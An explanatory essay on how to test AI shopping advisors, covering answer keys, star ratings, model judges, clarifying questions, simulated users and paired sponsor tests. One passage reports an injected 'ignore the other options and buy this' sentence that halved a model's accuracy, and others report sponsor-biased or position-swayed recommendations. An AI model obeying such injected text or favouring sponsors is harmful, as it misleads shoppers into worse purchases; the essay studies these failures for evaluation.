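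Labels like these can therefore settle whether a product meets a requirement that the user stated and the sources document clearly. They can't settle how much the user cares about comfort compared with microphones, because the user never said. GPT-5.5 supplied the weights, and the annotators had no better information than it did. The labels also can't settle how firm a requirement is. Under this ranking, headphones with 30 hours of battery life beat a pair with 29 hours even if the second pair is much more comfortable and costs half as much. Some users who wrote "at least 30 hours" would want that ranking, but others would be annoyed that the advisor never mentioned the second pair.

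### When the test allows only one right product

Another benchmark needs no weights because each query has a single right answer. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built shopping cases in which one product matches everything the user asked for, such as the brand, material and color, and each rival misses exactly one of these requirements. The matching product therefore dominates its rivals, as long as nothing else differs.

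Tang and colleagues then added a sentence to one of the rivals and checked whether the models still chose the full match. In some cases, the sentence was an instruction to ignore the other options and buy that rival. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 40.5%. This is a clear failure because the instruction contains no information about the product.

Other added sentences are harder to dismiss, such as one advertising a flash sale with 90% off. Suppose the full match costs $100 and the rival, the same product from a brand the user likes less, is on sale for $10. The full match is then the right answer only if the user would pay more than $90 extra for the preferred brand. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 86% to 68% with this kind of sentence, but some of the answers marked wrong could be good advice. Although there might be reasons to distrust the sale, the answer key would count the cheaper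 product as wrong even if the sale were real.

A claim that thousands of people bought the rival last month lowered accuracy by 18.5 to 24.5 points for the four main models. High sales are weak evidence of quality, so it may also be reasonable for the models to switch to the rival sometimes, though probably not in a quarter of all recommendations. The authors assume that none of the added sentences changes how good a product is for the user, which is obviously true of the command to ignore other options but false of the discount.

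Wen and colleagues use a more cautious design, in which several of the 20 or so candidates can meet all the requirements. An evaluator can count how often an advisor's first choice breaks a requirement without assuming that only one of the other candidates was right.

### Test scores and star ratings

An evaluator could also rank products by a quality score, such as the scores out of 10 in the headphone example, without considering the individual user. The source of the scores matters a lot. *Navigating by the Stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings on Amazon with scores from Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests products side by side. The comparison covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, where people mostly agree on what makes a product better.

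The product with the higher user rating also had the better test score only 57% of the time, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Consumers’ trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). If an evaluator used star ratings as the answer key, an advisor that always picked the product with the better test score from a pair would be marked right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for an advisor that picked at random.

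The errors also favor more expensive products and premium brands, which got higher ratings than other products with the same test score. An answer key based on ratings would therefore tend to reward an advisor that steers people toward expensive brands, the behavior that many tests of conflicted advice are designed to detect.

Zac and Gal's chatbot users spent more without getting higher-rated clothes. The lean toward expensive products can't explain this, since it would have raised the ratings of the clothes they bought. But if clothing ratings are as noisy as the ratings discussed here, the noise could have hidden a modest improvement in quality.

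A published commentary, *Imperfect Progress*, objects that user reviews often greatly improve people's estimates of quality, and that only a small minority of shoppers use Consumer Reports. The finding that user ratings match expert test results only weakly seems solid, because Köcher and Köcher found the same in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*. Its meaning is less clear. Users may be rating things that the testers ignore, such as whether a helmet looks good. If so, the disagreement would not show that the ratings are wrong, since users have every right to care about those things.

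The best evidence against this defense doesn't depend on Consumer Reports. De Langhe and colleagues found that ratings don't predict the resale prices of used products. If high ratings reflected something lasting that people value, buyers of used goods should be willing to pay for it. Looks could matter to the first owner and wear off before resale, but that seems unlikely to explain much across 120 categories. Part of the problem is that many products have too few ratings for the average to mean much.

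For smoke alarms and car seats, then, an evaluator should prefer test scores to star ratings. The evaluator still has to weigh either measure against price, and ratings make this harder. An earlier version of *Navigating by the Stars* reported that consumers believe ratings reflect quality minus price. An evaluator who shared that belief would not account for price separately. But ratings tend to be higher for expensive products, so the answer key would hardly penalize a high price.

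### Language models as judges

Experts are expensive, and a large test can produce thousands of replies, so evaluators often use a language model to judge them. But the models that judged replies for Maier and colleagues gave conflicting answers even about which flight a reply had recommended, and deciding which flight was best for the customer is harder.

The human check of SafeGEO's labels is more encouraging. GPT-5.5 agreed with one annotator 81.7% of the time, and with the other 77.8%, about which of two products was better for the user. The annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time, so the model agreed with them about as often as a third annotator would have.

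That is useful, but the annotators were neither audio engineers nor the people who wanted the headphones. All three judges read the same documents and had to guess the same missing preferences, so they could agree perfectly and still be wrong about the user. If all three assumed that a frequent flier cares most about comfort, they would give the same wrong answer for someone who spends every flight on calls.

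Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment comes closer to testing whether a model agrees with the user. Even after seeing 13 of a person's choices, Claude got about a quarter of the new ones wrong. This suggests that a model judge will often disagree with users about what suits them, even with a short history of their choices, although choosing between lotteries is not much like choosing headphones.

A judge that isn't given the user's willingness to pay for quality has to apply its own trade-off between price and quality. If judges differ as much as the models that chose hotels in Kireyev's benchmark, an advisor could pass or fail depending on which model graded it. The evaluator can prevent this by including the user's willingness to pay in the judge's instructions, when it is known. Otherwise, asking the judge only whether the recommendation meets the stated requirements is safer.

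The same tricks that mislead advisors can also mislead judges. In their review of earlier work, Tang and colleagues note that models can match experts on some evaluation tasks, but that longer answers, claims of authority and the order of the options can sway the models' judgments. Suppose a seller's page, presented as an independent buyer's guide, falsely claims that a pair of headphones lasts 30 hours. If an advisor relies on that claim and recommends the headphones, a judge that reads the same page may also accept the claim and mark the recommendation as correct.

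Asking a model to explain itself doesn't reliably fix the problem. When Wen and colleagues required Qwen3.6-27B to give reasons and cite sources, the share of cases in which a flawed product reached its top three rose from 78% to 86%. When they had it list the evidence for and against each important claim before ranking, the share fell to 39%. They tested models giving advice, not judges, but a judge has to weigh the same pages. It should therefore check each claim separately and have at least one source that the seller didn't write.

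## What is the right advice when the user has said too little?

When GPT-5.5 and two human annotators labeled products for a frequent flier, all three had to guess how much that user cared about microphones. An advisor often has to make similar guesses, though unlike the annotators it can ask the user. When it does guess, how well its advice turns out for the user may not show whether the advice was sensible or careless.

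Take the headphone user who has said only that they want to spend under $200. Suppose again that half of such users would pay $20 for each extra point of quality and half would pay $70. B is then $30 worse than A for the $20 users and $45 better for the $70 users. An advisor that can't tell them apart should recommend B, because its average gain over A is

0.5 × $45 − 0.5 × $30 = $7.50

B is the best recommendation given what the advisor knows, but it is not actually the best option for half of the users. An evaluator who marks every recommendation against the option that was actually best for the user will give this advisor 50%, the same score as an advisor that always recommends A or one that tosses a coin.

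The worse advisor can even get the higher marks. If 55% of the users are $20 users, recommending A to everyone is right 55% of the time and recommending B only 45%. But recommending B leaves users $3.75 better off on average, because the people it suits gain more than the others lose. Adding up regret in dollars over many users corrects this, but an advisor can still score well on a single case by luck. An advisor that recommends A without reading the request has zero regret whenever the user is a $20 user.

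Judging advice by what the advisor knew removes the effect of luck, but the evaluator must know how common each kind of user is. If $20 users make up 60% of all users, A and B tie, and if they make up more, A is the right recommendation. Surveys like the one of Hong Kong hotel guests can provide rough estimates of these shares. This standard can also be too lenient, because an advisor that never asks questions can still get full marks if the evaluator considers only what the user volunteered.

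### How much is a question worth?

An advisor that knew which group the user belonged to would recommend A to the $20 users and B to the $70 users.

| What the advisor does | Gain over A, $20 users | Gain over A, $70 users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recommends A | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Always recommends B | −$30 | $45 | $7.50 |
| Learns the group first | $0 | $45 | $22.50 |

Learning the group raises the average gain from $7.50 to $22.50, so a question that reveals it is worth up to $15 per user. *Value of Information* (2026), which applies this reasoning to AI agents, has a general formula:

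value of a question = [sum over answers *y* of *P*(*y*) × (expected utility of the best option after *y*)] − (expected utility of the best option now)

Here *P*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, and stops when no question's value exceeds its penalty. The idea predates chatbots, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) connects it to research on eliciting people's utilities and to Horvitz's principles for software assistants, one of which is to use "dialog to resolve key uncertainties".

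The headphone question is worth the full $15 only if users answer accurately. Suppose the advisor asks, "Would you pay $60 more for noticeably better sound?" and 80% of each group give the answer that fits them. After a yes, B's expected gain over A is 0.8 × $45 − 0.2 × $30 = $30. After a no, B would be $15 worse on average, so the advisor recommends A. The average gain falls from $22.50 to $15, so the question is worth only $7.50. If 60% or fewer answer accurately, the question is worth nothing, because B is at least as good as A even after a no.

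A question is also useless if every likely answer leads to the same recommendation. For example, both groups would say yes to "Does sound quality matter to you?", even though the question seems relevant.

One answer can settle several things at once. In the model in *When to Ask a Question* (2026), a user has *n* preferences, the system asks about *k* of them and guesses the rest, and *B* is the number of wrong guesses. The user's utility is

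*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*

so each question costs as much as one wrong guess. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no preferences, each as likely to be yes as no. If they are unrelated, a question costs 1 and prevents half a wrong guess on average, so the system should ask nothing and settle for an expected utility of 5. If one answer reveals all ten, asking it raises the utility to 9. For headphones, "Will you wear them on planes?" is closer to the second kind of question, since the answer bears on noise canceling, battery life and comfort. The equal costs are only a starting point, and the paper also tries other ratios.

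An advisor can sometimes recommend more than one product instead of asking a question. Cao and Hu, in *A Solicit-Then-Suggest Model of Agentic Purchasing* (2026), model an AI agent that asks several rounds of questions and then suggests a set of products for the customer to choose from. In the headphones example, showing both A and B and explaining what the extra $60 buys could gain the whole $22.50, provided users can tell what better sound is worth to them. A test that accepts only one product name can't give credit for such an answer.

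The fairest comparison is therefore with the best the advisor could have done from the same opening request, including any questions it had time to ask. Suppose answering a question costs the user $2 worth of trouble. An advisor that recommends B without asking has chosen the right headphones for what it knew, but its failure to ask costs users an average of $13. If the test allows only one reply, the advisor can't ask before recommending, so B is the right answer.

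### A truthful answer to the wrong question

A truthful answer can still mislead, as it did with Li's two invented headphone users, who both chose comfort over battery life but needed different pairs. Li gives each product a score out of 10 on three features and each user a private set of weights that add up to 1:

*U* = [sum over features of weight × score / 10] − (price − lowest price) / 400

Pair X costs $103 and pair Y costs $114. Both score 6 for battery. Y is better on comfort (10 against 4), while X is better on the feature missing from the question (9 against 4).

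| | Weight on the omitted feature | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Utility of X | Utility of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| The other user | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.530 | 0.801 |

The recommender chose Y for both, which was reasonable given their answer. The question was at fault because it compared a feature the pairs differ on with one they don't.

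In Li's 40 simulated cases, asking this way lowered mean utility by 0.0547 (95% interval 0.0291 to 0.0828). The whole loss came from the 12 cases in which the recommendation got worse, by about 0.18 each. When Li replaced the language model that made the recommendations with a fixed statistical rule, the loss was almost the same (0.0540), which suggests that the questions caused it rather than the recommender.

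Five of the 20 recommendations that the AI judge rated consistent with the users' answers had a regret above 0.05. To catch such cases, an evaluator has to score the conversation from the opening request onward, because the important information is already missing by the time the recommender receives the user's answer.

Li also tested a way to check a recommendation without knowing the user's weights, which is to find the largest regret under any set of weights that fits the answer. Utility is linear in the weights, so the largest regret is always at an extreme, and the evaluator has to try only a few sets of weights.

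For the two pairs of headphones, someone who cares only about the omitted feature could also have answered "comfort", and would lose about 0.53 by getting Y. Someone who cares only about comfort would lose about 0.57 by getting X, so neither recommendation is safe. If the assistant had instead asked about comfort and the omitted feature, recommending the pair that matched the answer would have kept the worst possible regret below 0.03, whichever answer the user gave.

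Li approved a recommendation if its worst-case regret was at most 0.05. This check approved 34 of the 40 recommendations after neutral questions but only 16 after one-sided ones. The check is too cautious. In 16 cases the sponsored product was the best, but after a one-sided question the check approved only four of these. When it withheld approval, a second, neutral question reduced the average regret to 0.0008, but asking the neutral question at the start did equally well and was less work for the user.

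All these losses depend on utilities that Li invented. The formula equates $400 of price with one unit of utility, so the average loss corresponds to about $22, but a different divisor would have given a different figure. Li doesn't present the numbers as anyone's willingness to pay. The 40 cases also share one template, in which two products each win on one feature and tie on the third. That template makes it easy to ask a misleading question. With ten features and several rivals, leaving out one feature might matter less, or the user might mention it.

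Merely telling the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale changed no recommendations, probably because in 39 of 40 cases the questioner still asked about both features that mattered.

### When the user doesn't know yet

A question helps only if the user can answer it. A first-time buyer of hiking boots may not know that tread depth affects where they can walk safely, so asking what depth they want is useless. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that people often form such preferences during the conversation, and that a good advisor helps them do so.

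Economists distinguish preferences by what people need before they can state them. People can state some preferences at once, such as a maximum price. They can form others only after seeing examples, and some, such as a preference between two unfamiliar fabrics, only after an explanation.

To check this, they asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and to give their preferences on ten features. Participants could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

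The study is small, with mostly young participants recruited by word of mouth, but it is enough to show that a test shouldn't assume every user can answer every question. It is weaker evidence that the help worked, because the researchers counted any written answer as a preference and no participant bought a sweater. Someone who has just read an explanation of shoulder styles may name one mainly to fill in the form.

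Earlier research with real users also supports showing examples. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (2011) describes a search tool that shows people products to react to and never forces them to state a preference they don't yet have. In a study of 40 people, suggesting further examples increased the accuracy of their decisions by up to 78% for about the same effort.

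Saracay and colleagues built their idea into a benchmark called CoShop, with 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books. Each user starts with a few preferences and gains another only when the advisor brings up the relevant feature in a way that fits that preference, through a question, an example or an explanation. After up to five turns, the advisor searches the catalog and recommends five items. The simulated user picks one, and the advisor succeeds only if it is the user's target item.

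Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received all the preferences at the start, and 27.6% of the time when it had to draw them out in conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% in any category, and the best score for books was 20%. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but they described the examples in little detail and did not volunteer technical explanations. Replacing their descriptions with full catalog descriptions raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 36% to 46%.

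### Does the target deserve to be called best?

A CoShop user's target is the last item a real person bought, or the last one they rated at least 4 out of 5. Like other held-out items, it may not have been the best one for that person. They may have bought it as a gift, returned it, or never seen a better one.

CoShop then treats every feature of the target, about 37 on average for clothing, as something the user wants. If the real person bought a gray sweater because the green one had sold out, the simulated user wants gray. An advisor that finds the green one in the catalog gets no credit, although the person would have been happier with it.

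The 94.3% therefore measures how well the model finds an item from a nearly complete description, not how well it judges what suits someone. Likewise, when the score is 27.6%, some of the other 72.4% of users may still have got a sweater that they would have liked as much as the target. *Shopping Companion* avoids this problem by accepting any product that meets the stated need and all the preferences, although the evaluators still derived those preferences from a product.

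The fall from 94.3% to 27.6% is more informative than either figure alone, because the targets are the same in both conditions. The model did not get the information it needed from the conversation. However, part of the difficulty comes from how the simulated users work. The benchmark uses purchase statistics, not the sweater study, to decide which preferences a user can state without help. It assumes that all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author's name, although many real readers would name a favorite author in their first message.

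CoShop is also in tension with the theory behind it. If people construct their preferences in conversation, two good explanations could lead the same person to different sweaters. In CoShop, the target sweater fixes the user's preferences in advance, so an explanation can only reveal them. This gives the evaluator a stable answer key, but the test can't detect an advisor that shapes what people want, because a simulated user who hears wool praised still wants whatever fabric the target is made of.

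### Preferences that bend, and wishes no product can meet

Users also compromise, ask for things that don't exist and change their minds when they see something new. *ACCORD* (2026) tests AI agents on 100 shopping and 100 travel cases that include all of these behaviors. The table gives the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five models tested. A score of 1 means the agent satisfied every preference of that kind.

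| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | A shoe size | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A non-GMO protein powder, if possible | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible to satisfy | Strawberry flavor, with vanilla as the fallback | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Formed on seeing an option | Checked luggage, once a flight includes it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The request and the right advice differ most clearly when no product fits the request. If a user asks for strawberry and it is unavailable, an answer key that accepts only strawberry would fail every advisor. *ACCORD* gives full credit for vanilla in this case, but the simulated user mentions vanilla only after the agent explains that strawberry is unavailable, so an agent that picks another flavor without saying so can't reliably earn that credit.

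In both shopping and travel, every model satisfied all of the user's preferences in fewer than 30% of cases. Having the models state before each step whether they had unresolved doubts about the user didn't help consistently. It cut the share of travel cases that Llama 3.1 70B completed from 95.7% to 22.5%, mostly because the model used up its turns asking questions.

The very low shopping score for preferences formed on seeing an option is less alarming than it looks, because *ACCORD* builds each shopping case backward from a randomly chosen product. One user shopping for protein powder wants exactly 19 servings because the chosen product has 19, but says so only if the agent mentions that number. If the agent asks about size in general, the user answers evasively. Few real people would form such a preference on hearing the number. The travel preferences are more natural, and the score for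 them is nearly three times as high.

The average score also counts every preference equally. The user who wants protein powder is sensitive to gluten. If all six of that user's listed preferences count, a powder that misses only "gluten-free" scores 5/6, or 0.83. One that misses only "non-GMO" scores 0.90, because it still gets 4/10 of the credit for that preference. The two scores are close, but one powder could make the user ill. An evaluator could fix this by giving each preference its own weight, as Wen and colleagues did for the softer preferences in their labels.

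### Can a simulated user hold the truth?

Li, CoShop and *ACCORD* all rely on simulated users. Because the evaluator wrote each user's preferences, the evaluator knows which option is best for that user and can score the recommendation exactly. It is much less certain that simulated users talk and choose as people would, or that real people have preferences like these.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested how simulated users talk. They had 451 people and 31 language models play the same customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, always with the same AI agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users.

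The simulated users made the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the user, only 1% of its messages were short and 49% were polite, compared with 29% and 15% of people's messages. Simulated customers tended to give their name, email address and order number all at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return.

A test of how well an advisor asks questions depends heavily on how the simulated user behaves. If the simulated user volunteers that they would pay $70 a point, the advisor doesn't have to ask. If they answer every question accurately, the question about sound is worth $15, but it might be worth half that with real users. An advisor could therefore do well in the test and still be poor at getting the same information from a real person who writes "need headphones, under 200".

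Simulated users also give higher ratings than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's overall performance higher by 18% of the length of the scale. An evaluator who fixed the simulated user's preferences in advance should calculate the advice's utility from those preferences instead of using the simulated user's rating.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the model that played the customer moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria also carried out 18 of the retail tasks with the agent. With American users, the agent succeeded 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three out of five attempts with a simulated user, and 31% of the time on tasks where it had failed all five.

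Some of the second gap is probably due to chance. An agent that completes a task one time in five will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, and the researchers sorted the tasks by those same five attempts. Chance is a less obvious explanation for the shortfall on the middling tasks.

The errors also differ between groups of people. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and simulated users predicted its success with the second group much less accurately. An advisor that understands some customers well and others badly could therefore pass a test that relies on simulated users.

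Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failures with people and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the first group and 40% of the second. In a test of advice, many of these failures would be the advisor's responsibility, because noticing that a customer has misunderstood something is part of giving good advice.

Agreement among several simulators doesn't show that they are right. *Wrong Together* (2026) points out that models may agree because they share an error, and that comparing two groups can cancel part of that error. If simulated users make every advisor look 14 points better, the difference between two advisors may still be correct. But if simulated users reveal everything without being asked, they help an advisor that asks poor questions more than one that asks good ones, and the error doesn't cancel.

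*UserArena* (2026) checked eight user simulators against a real experiment in which a shop had compared two ways of ranking products. All eight correctly predicted which ranking would get more clicks, but their estimates of the difference varied widely. The best estimate was 71% of the true difference, while GPT-6 Luna's was more than twice the true figure and a small Qwen model's was less than 1% of it. This is only one experiment, and clicks are a poor measure of what is good for shoppers, but the results suggest that simulated users are more reliable for judging which of two advisors is better than for judging how much better it is.

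A test of bad advice also needs simulated users who react to it as people do. To check whether they do, *ConvApparel* (2026) collected people's conversations with good and deliberately bad clothing recommenders. Every simulator fell short of realistic behavior, but those built from data on real conversations adapted to unfamiliar behavior better than a model that was only told to act like a shopper.

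An evaluator can reduce these problems by keeping the preferences in a fixed table and using the language model only to put the answers into words. Li's main experiment simulated the user without a language model, using only a rule that compared the two weights. Hiding the target product from the model that plays the user is also important. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a guide to building AI recommenders, warns that a simulated user can give the target away. CoShop guards against this by basing each message only on the preferences the user has formed so far.

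None of this makes the preferences realistic, but an evaluator could draw them from surveys in which people made real trade-offs, so that the simulated shoppers differ in roughly the way real ones do. Zhou and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set to see whether the agents rank the same. Their participants played assigned customers, though, so their responses can be used to check how people talk but not what they want. For a test of advice, at least some of the people should be shopping for something they actually need.

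## Can a test detect bad advice without naming the best option?

Suppose a user asks an advisor for headphones in two separate conversations, in the same words. In the first, the maker of pair A sponsors the advisor, and the advisor recommends A. In the second, the maker of pair B is the sponsor, and the advisor recommends B. The user and the headphones were the same both times, so if one pair is best for the user, at least one recommendation was wrong. The evaluator can conclude this without knowing how much the user would pay for better quality.

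In a paired test, an evaluator deliberately runs the same case twice with one feature changed. The feature might be the sponsor, the order of the products or whom the advisor is told to serve, but it must not affect how good each product is for the user.

### From changed answers to an error rate

When two recommendations for the same user differ, at most one of them can be the best option. Every changed case therefore contains at least one error in two recommendations, and averaging over all the cases gives

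error rate ≥ (rate of change) / 2

If an advisor answers each of 100 cases twice and changes its answer in 40 of them, at least 40 of its 200 recommendations were wrong, or 20%. The true figure may be much higher, since both answers in a changed case can be wrong, and unchanged answers can be wrong too.

Li's simulated shoppers can be used to check this bound, because Li knew which product was best for each of them. The 40 cases were 20 situations, each run twice, once with each product sponsored. Li's figures imply that after one-sided questions, the advisor recommended whichever product was sponsored in 12 of the 20 situations. By the bound, at least 12 of the 40 recommendations were therefore wrong, and the same number were worse than after a neutral question. The bound is this close only because the advisor usually recommended the better product when it was sponsored.

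Running each case more often gives a stronger bound. Only one product can be best, so the advisor can't have been right more often than it gave its most common answer:

error rate ≥ 1 − (share of runs with the most common answer)

An advisor that recommends products A, B and A in three runs of the same question was wrong at least once. If it recommends three different products, it was wrong at least twice.

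### When two options are equally good

The argument fails when the options are tied. For a user who would pay exactly $40 a point, A and B are equally good, so an advisor that switches between them has made no mistake. If as many as 15% of the cases could be ties, the evaluator has to subtract 15 percentage points from the rate of change, and a 40% rate then implies an error rate of only 12.5%.

Near-ties are more common and cause a different problem, since the bound counts a 50-cent loss and a $500 loss as one error each. The evaluator can put the bound in terms of utility instead. The best option is at least as good as the better of the two recommendations, so the worse one has a regret of at least the gap between them:

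average regret over the two runs ≥ |*U*(first recommendation) − *U*(second recommendation)| / 2

This holds even when there are ties. An advisor that switches between B and C costs the user at least $5 on average, because C is at least $10 worse than B for everyone. If it switches between A and B, an evaluator who knows nothing about the user can't conclude that the user lost anything. A paired test is therefore most useful when one option is known to be better by some minimum amount, as with Wu and colleagues' flights.

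*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) uses price to create such a gap. The study adds a marketing cue, such as a claim of scarcity, to one of two products, then raises that product's price until an AI shopping agent picks it only half the time. In six cue conditions, agents picked the product with the cue in at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the cue ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the product is a pair of $100 headphones that is otherwise no better than the alternative, buying it after those increases means overpaying by $1.60 to $21.40.

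The study also warns that a habit of picking the first option can look like indifference. If the evaluator shows each pair of products in both orders, a model that always picks the first will choose each product half the time, just as a coin toss would. The evaluator can tell them apart by comparing the two runs of each pair, because the model switches products every time while a coin toss would switch only about half the time. Five of the models in Kireyev's hotel test almost always picked the first hotel. A model that always does this is right in one run of each pair and wrong in the other, whatever the guest wants, unless the hotels are tied.

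### How much does advice change by itself?

Chatbots often give different answers when asked the same question again. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) measured this with 117 shopping questions that people had typed into chatbots, typically about eight words long. They asked each question three times, usually a few hours apart, on ChatGPT, on Gemini and in Google Search, where an AI Overview may appear. They also sent the questions to OpenAI's and Google's APIs, which software developers use to access the models. The 1,755 attempts produced 1,536 responses, and nearly all the missing ones were searches from which the researchers could not recover an AI Overview.

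The overlap between two responses is the number of products that appeared in both divided by the number that appeared in either. The table converts each overlap into the number of products that two lists of five would share. The last two columns cover only responses that recommended something.

| System | Overlap between repeats | Shared by two lists of five | Stated a preference in the first person | Asked the user a question |
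|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.178 | 1.5 | 79% | 82% |
| Gemini | 0.287 | 2.2 | 7% | 94% |
| AI Overviews | 0.421 | 3.0 | 2% | 97% |

The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A change in a list also isn't always an error, since an eight-word question leaves room for many good answers, and most of ChatGPT's responses grouped products by category to suit different buyers. The bound requires a single recommendation per run, but the audit compared whole lists. Still, ChatGPT usually stated a personal preference, which would have given many users a definite favorite from a list that might look quite different a few hours later.

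ChatGPT's lists differed from one another about as much as they differed from the lists in AI Overviews. An evaluator who ran ChatGPT once with each sponsor could easily get two very different lists and blame the sponsor for ordinary variation.

Some systems vary much less. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) studied the ads that online tools return to the AI agents calling them. They sent the same queries to 171 tools in five rounds, 15 minutes apart, and the ads in repeated responses had an overlap of 0.938. Changing the topic lowered the overlap by 0.42, and changing only the purpose of the query, for example by asking where to buy something, lowered it by 0.40. Because repeated responses vary so little, the evaluator can be confident that the change in the query caused the difference.

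For a chatbot, the evaluator needs several runs with each sponsor. To measure a sponsor's influence, the evaluator should compare how often the advisor recommends each product under each sponsor, because comparing how often recommendations differ between runs can make the influence look small. Suppose an advisor chooses between A and B, and recommends A 70% of the time when A is the sponsor and 30% of the time when B is. Two runs with the same sponsor differ 42% of the time, and two runs with different sponsors differ 58% of the time. The increase is only 16 points, although changing the sponsor moved A's share by 40 points. With two options and independent runs, the increase is always the square of the shift (0.4² = 0.16), so a 10-point shift would produce an increase of only one point.

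The error rate, by contrast, doesn't depend on why the answers changed. If each sponsor gets the same number of runs, this advisor recommends A in half of them and B in the other half, so half of its recommendations are wrong whichever pair is better.

Misread replies can also look like changed recommendations. If a model that records the recommendations gets 10% of them wrong, two replies that both recommend A will seem to differ 18% of the time. The judges that Maier and colleagues tried disagreed enough to make this a realistic worry.

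Where the evaluator runs the test also matters. Outsiders can invent sponsors when they test a model through an API, but they don't control the ads in the ChatGPT app. In the audit, the sources that the app and the API showed for the same question, submitted moments apart, overlapped by only 12%. A paired test through the API is therefore good evidence about that model with those instructions, but weaker evidence about the advice app users get.

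### Moving a product up the page

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store where they could change one thing at a time. Each page showed eight real Amazon products from one of eight categories, such as staplers or washing machines, in two rows of four. An AI agent looked at the page and bought one item for a "typical person" with no stated requirements.

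The researchers made 500 versions of the page for each category. In each version, they shuffled the products, varied their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigned labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. They then fitted a logit model to the agents' choices. The table shows how often an agent would buy a product after one change, if it would have bought that product 10% of the time before the change. The first row is calculated from the published weights.

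| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Add "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Raise rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Only the first row of the table is clear evidence of bad advice, because a stapler is no better at the top of a page than at the bottom. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up one row on the page offset roughly a doubling of its price. That figure is an extrapolation, since the price changes in the experiment were probably smaller, but a user could clearly pay much more without getting a better product.

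Buying more of a product with a higher rating is sensible. The "Overall Pick" label is harder to judge, since it may reflect quality on a real site and the agents couldn't know that these labels were random. If a random label led to the worse purchase, the user was still worse off, so the error bound applies, but it would be unfair to call the agent careless. The evaluator can remove the doubt by telling the agent that the labels are meaningless.

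The "Sponsored" label made the agents slightly less likely to buy a product. Wu and colleagues' models often favored sponsors, but those models were instructed to, while these agents only saw a label. Distrust of ads may be reasonable if weak products advertise more. But an advisor that avoids a sponsored product when it is the best one also gives bad advice, so a low rate of sponsored recommendations doesn't by itself show that the advice is good.

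When products are nearly tied, position effects do the user little harm. Allouah and colleagues also gave the agents pages where one product had a slight advantage over otherwise identical ones. GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheapest item about 9% of the time when its price was only slightly lower, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the best-rated one 28.7% of the time when it led by 0.1 stars. The agents made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger, and many of the mistakes they did make were small.

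Neither telling the agents to ignore position nor replacing the web page with a plain list of product data substantially reduced position's effect. After an update, Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the top row instead of the bottom. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. More recently, *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that position affected agents' final choices mainly when the agents were set to reason less. An evaluator should therefore test an advisor with the settings its users get.

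### Whom does the advisor work for?

A store could run the same model as the shopper's assistant and as its own sales assistant, changing only a line of instructions. Wadi and Ma tested the effect of such roles in *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026). According to Li, they varied whom an AI shopping agent was acting for. They state the result in their subtitle, "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders".

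The model's role doesn't change how good a product is for the shopper, so the error bound applies here too. If the model recommends B as the shopper's assistant and C as the store's, at least one recommendation is wrong for the shopper. The test doesn't establish that it is the one made for the store, because a model told to protect the shopper could become so wary of sponsors that it rejects a sponsored product that suits the shopper.

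A change in advice between roles is also weaker evidence of misconduct than a change between sponsors. A sales assistant that favors the store's products may be following its instructions, and many shoppers expect this. The change is more concerning if the store presents the assistant as working for the shopper.

### Judging how the advisor behaved

Financial regulators have long had to decide whether advice was poor without knowing which investment was best. They usually examine the adviser's conduct. For example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Regulation Best Interest in 2019. Its duty of care requires brokers to use reasonable diligence, care and skill when they recommend investments to ordinary customers.

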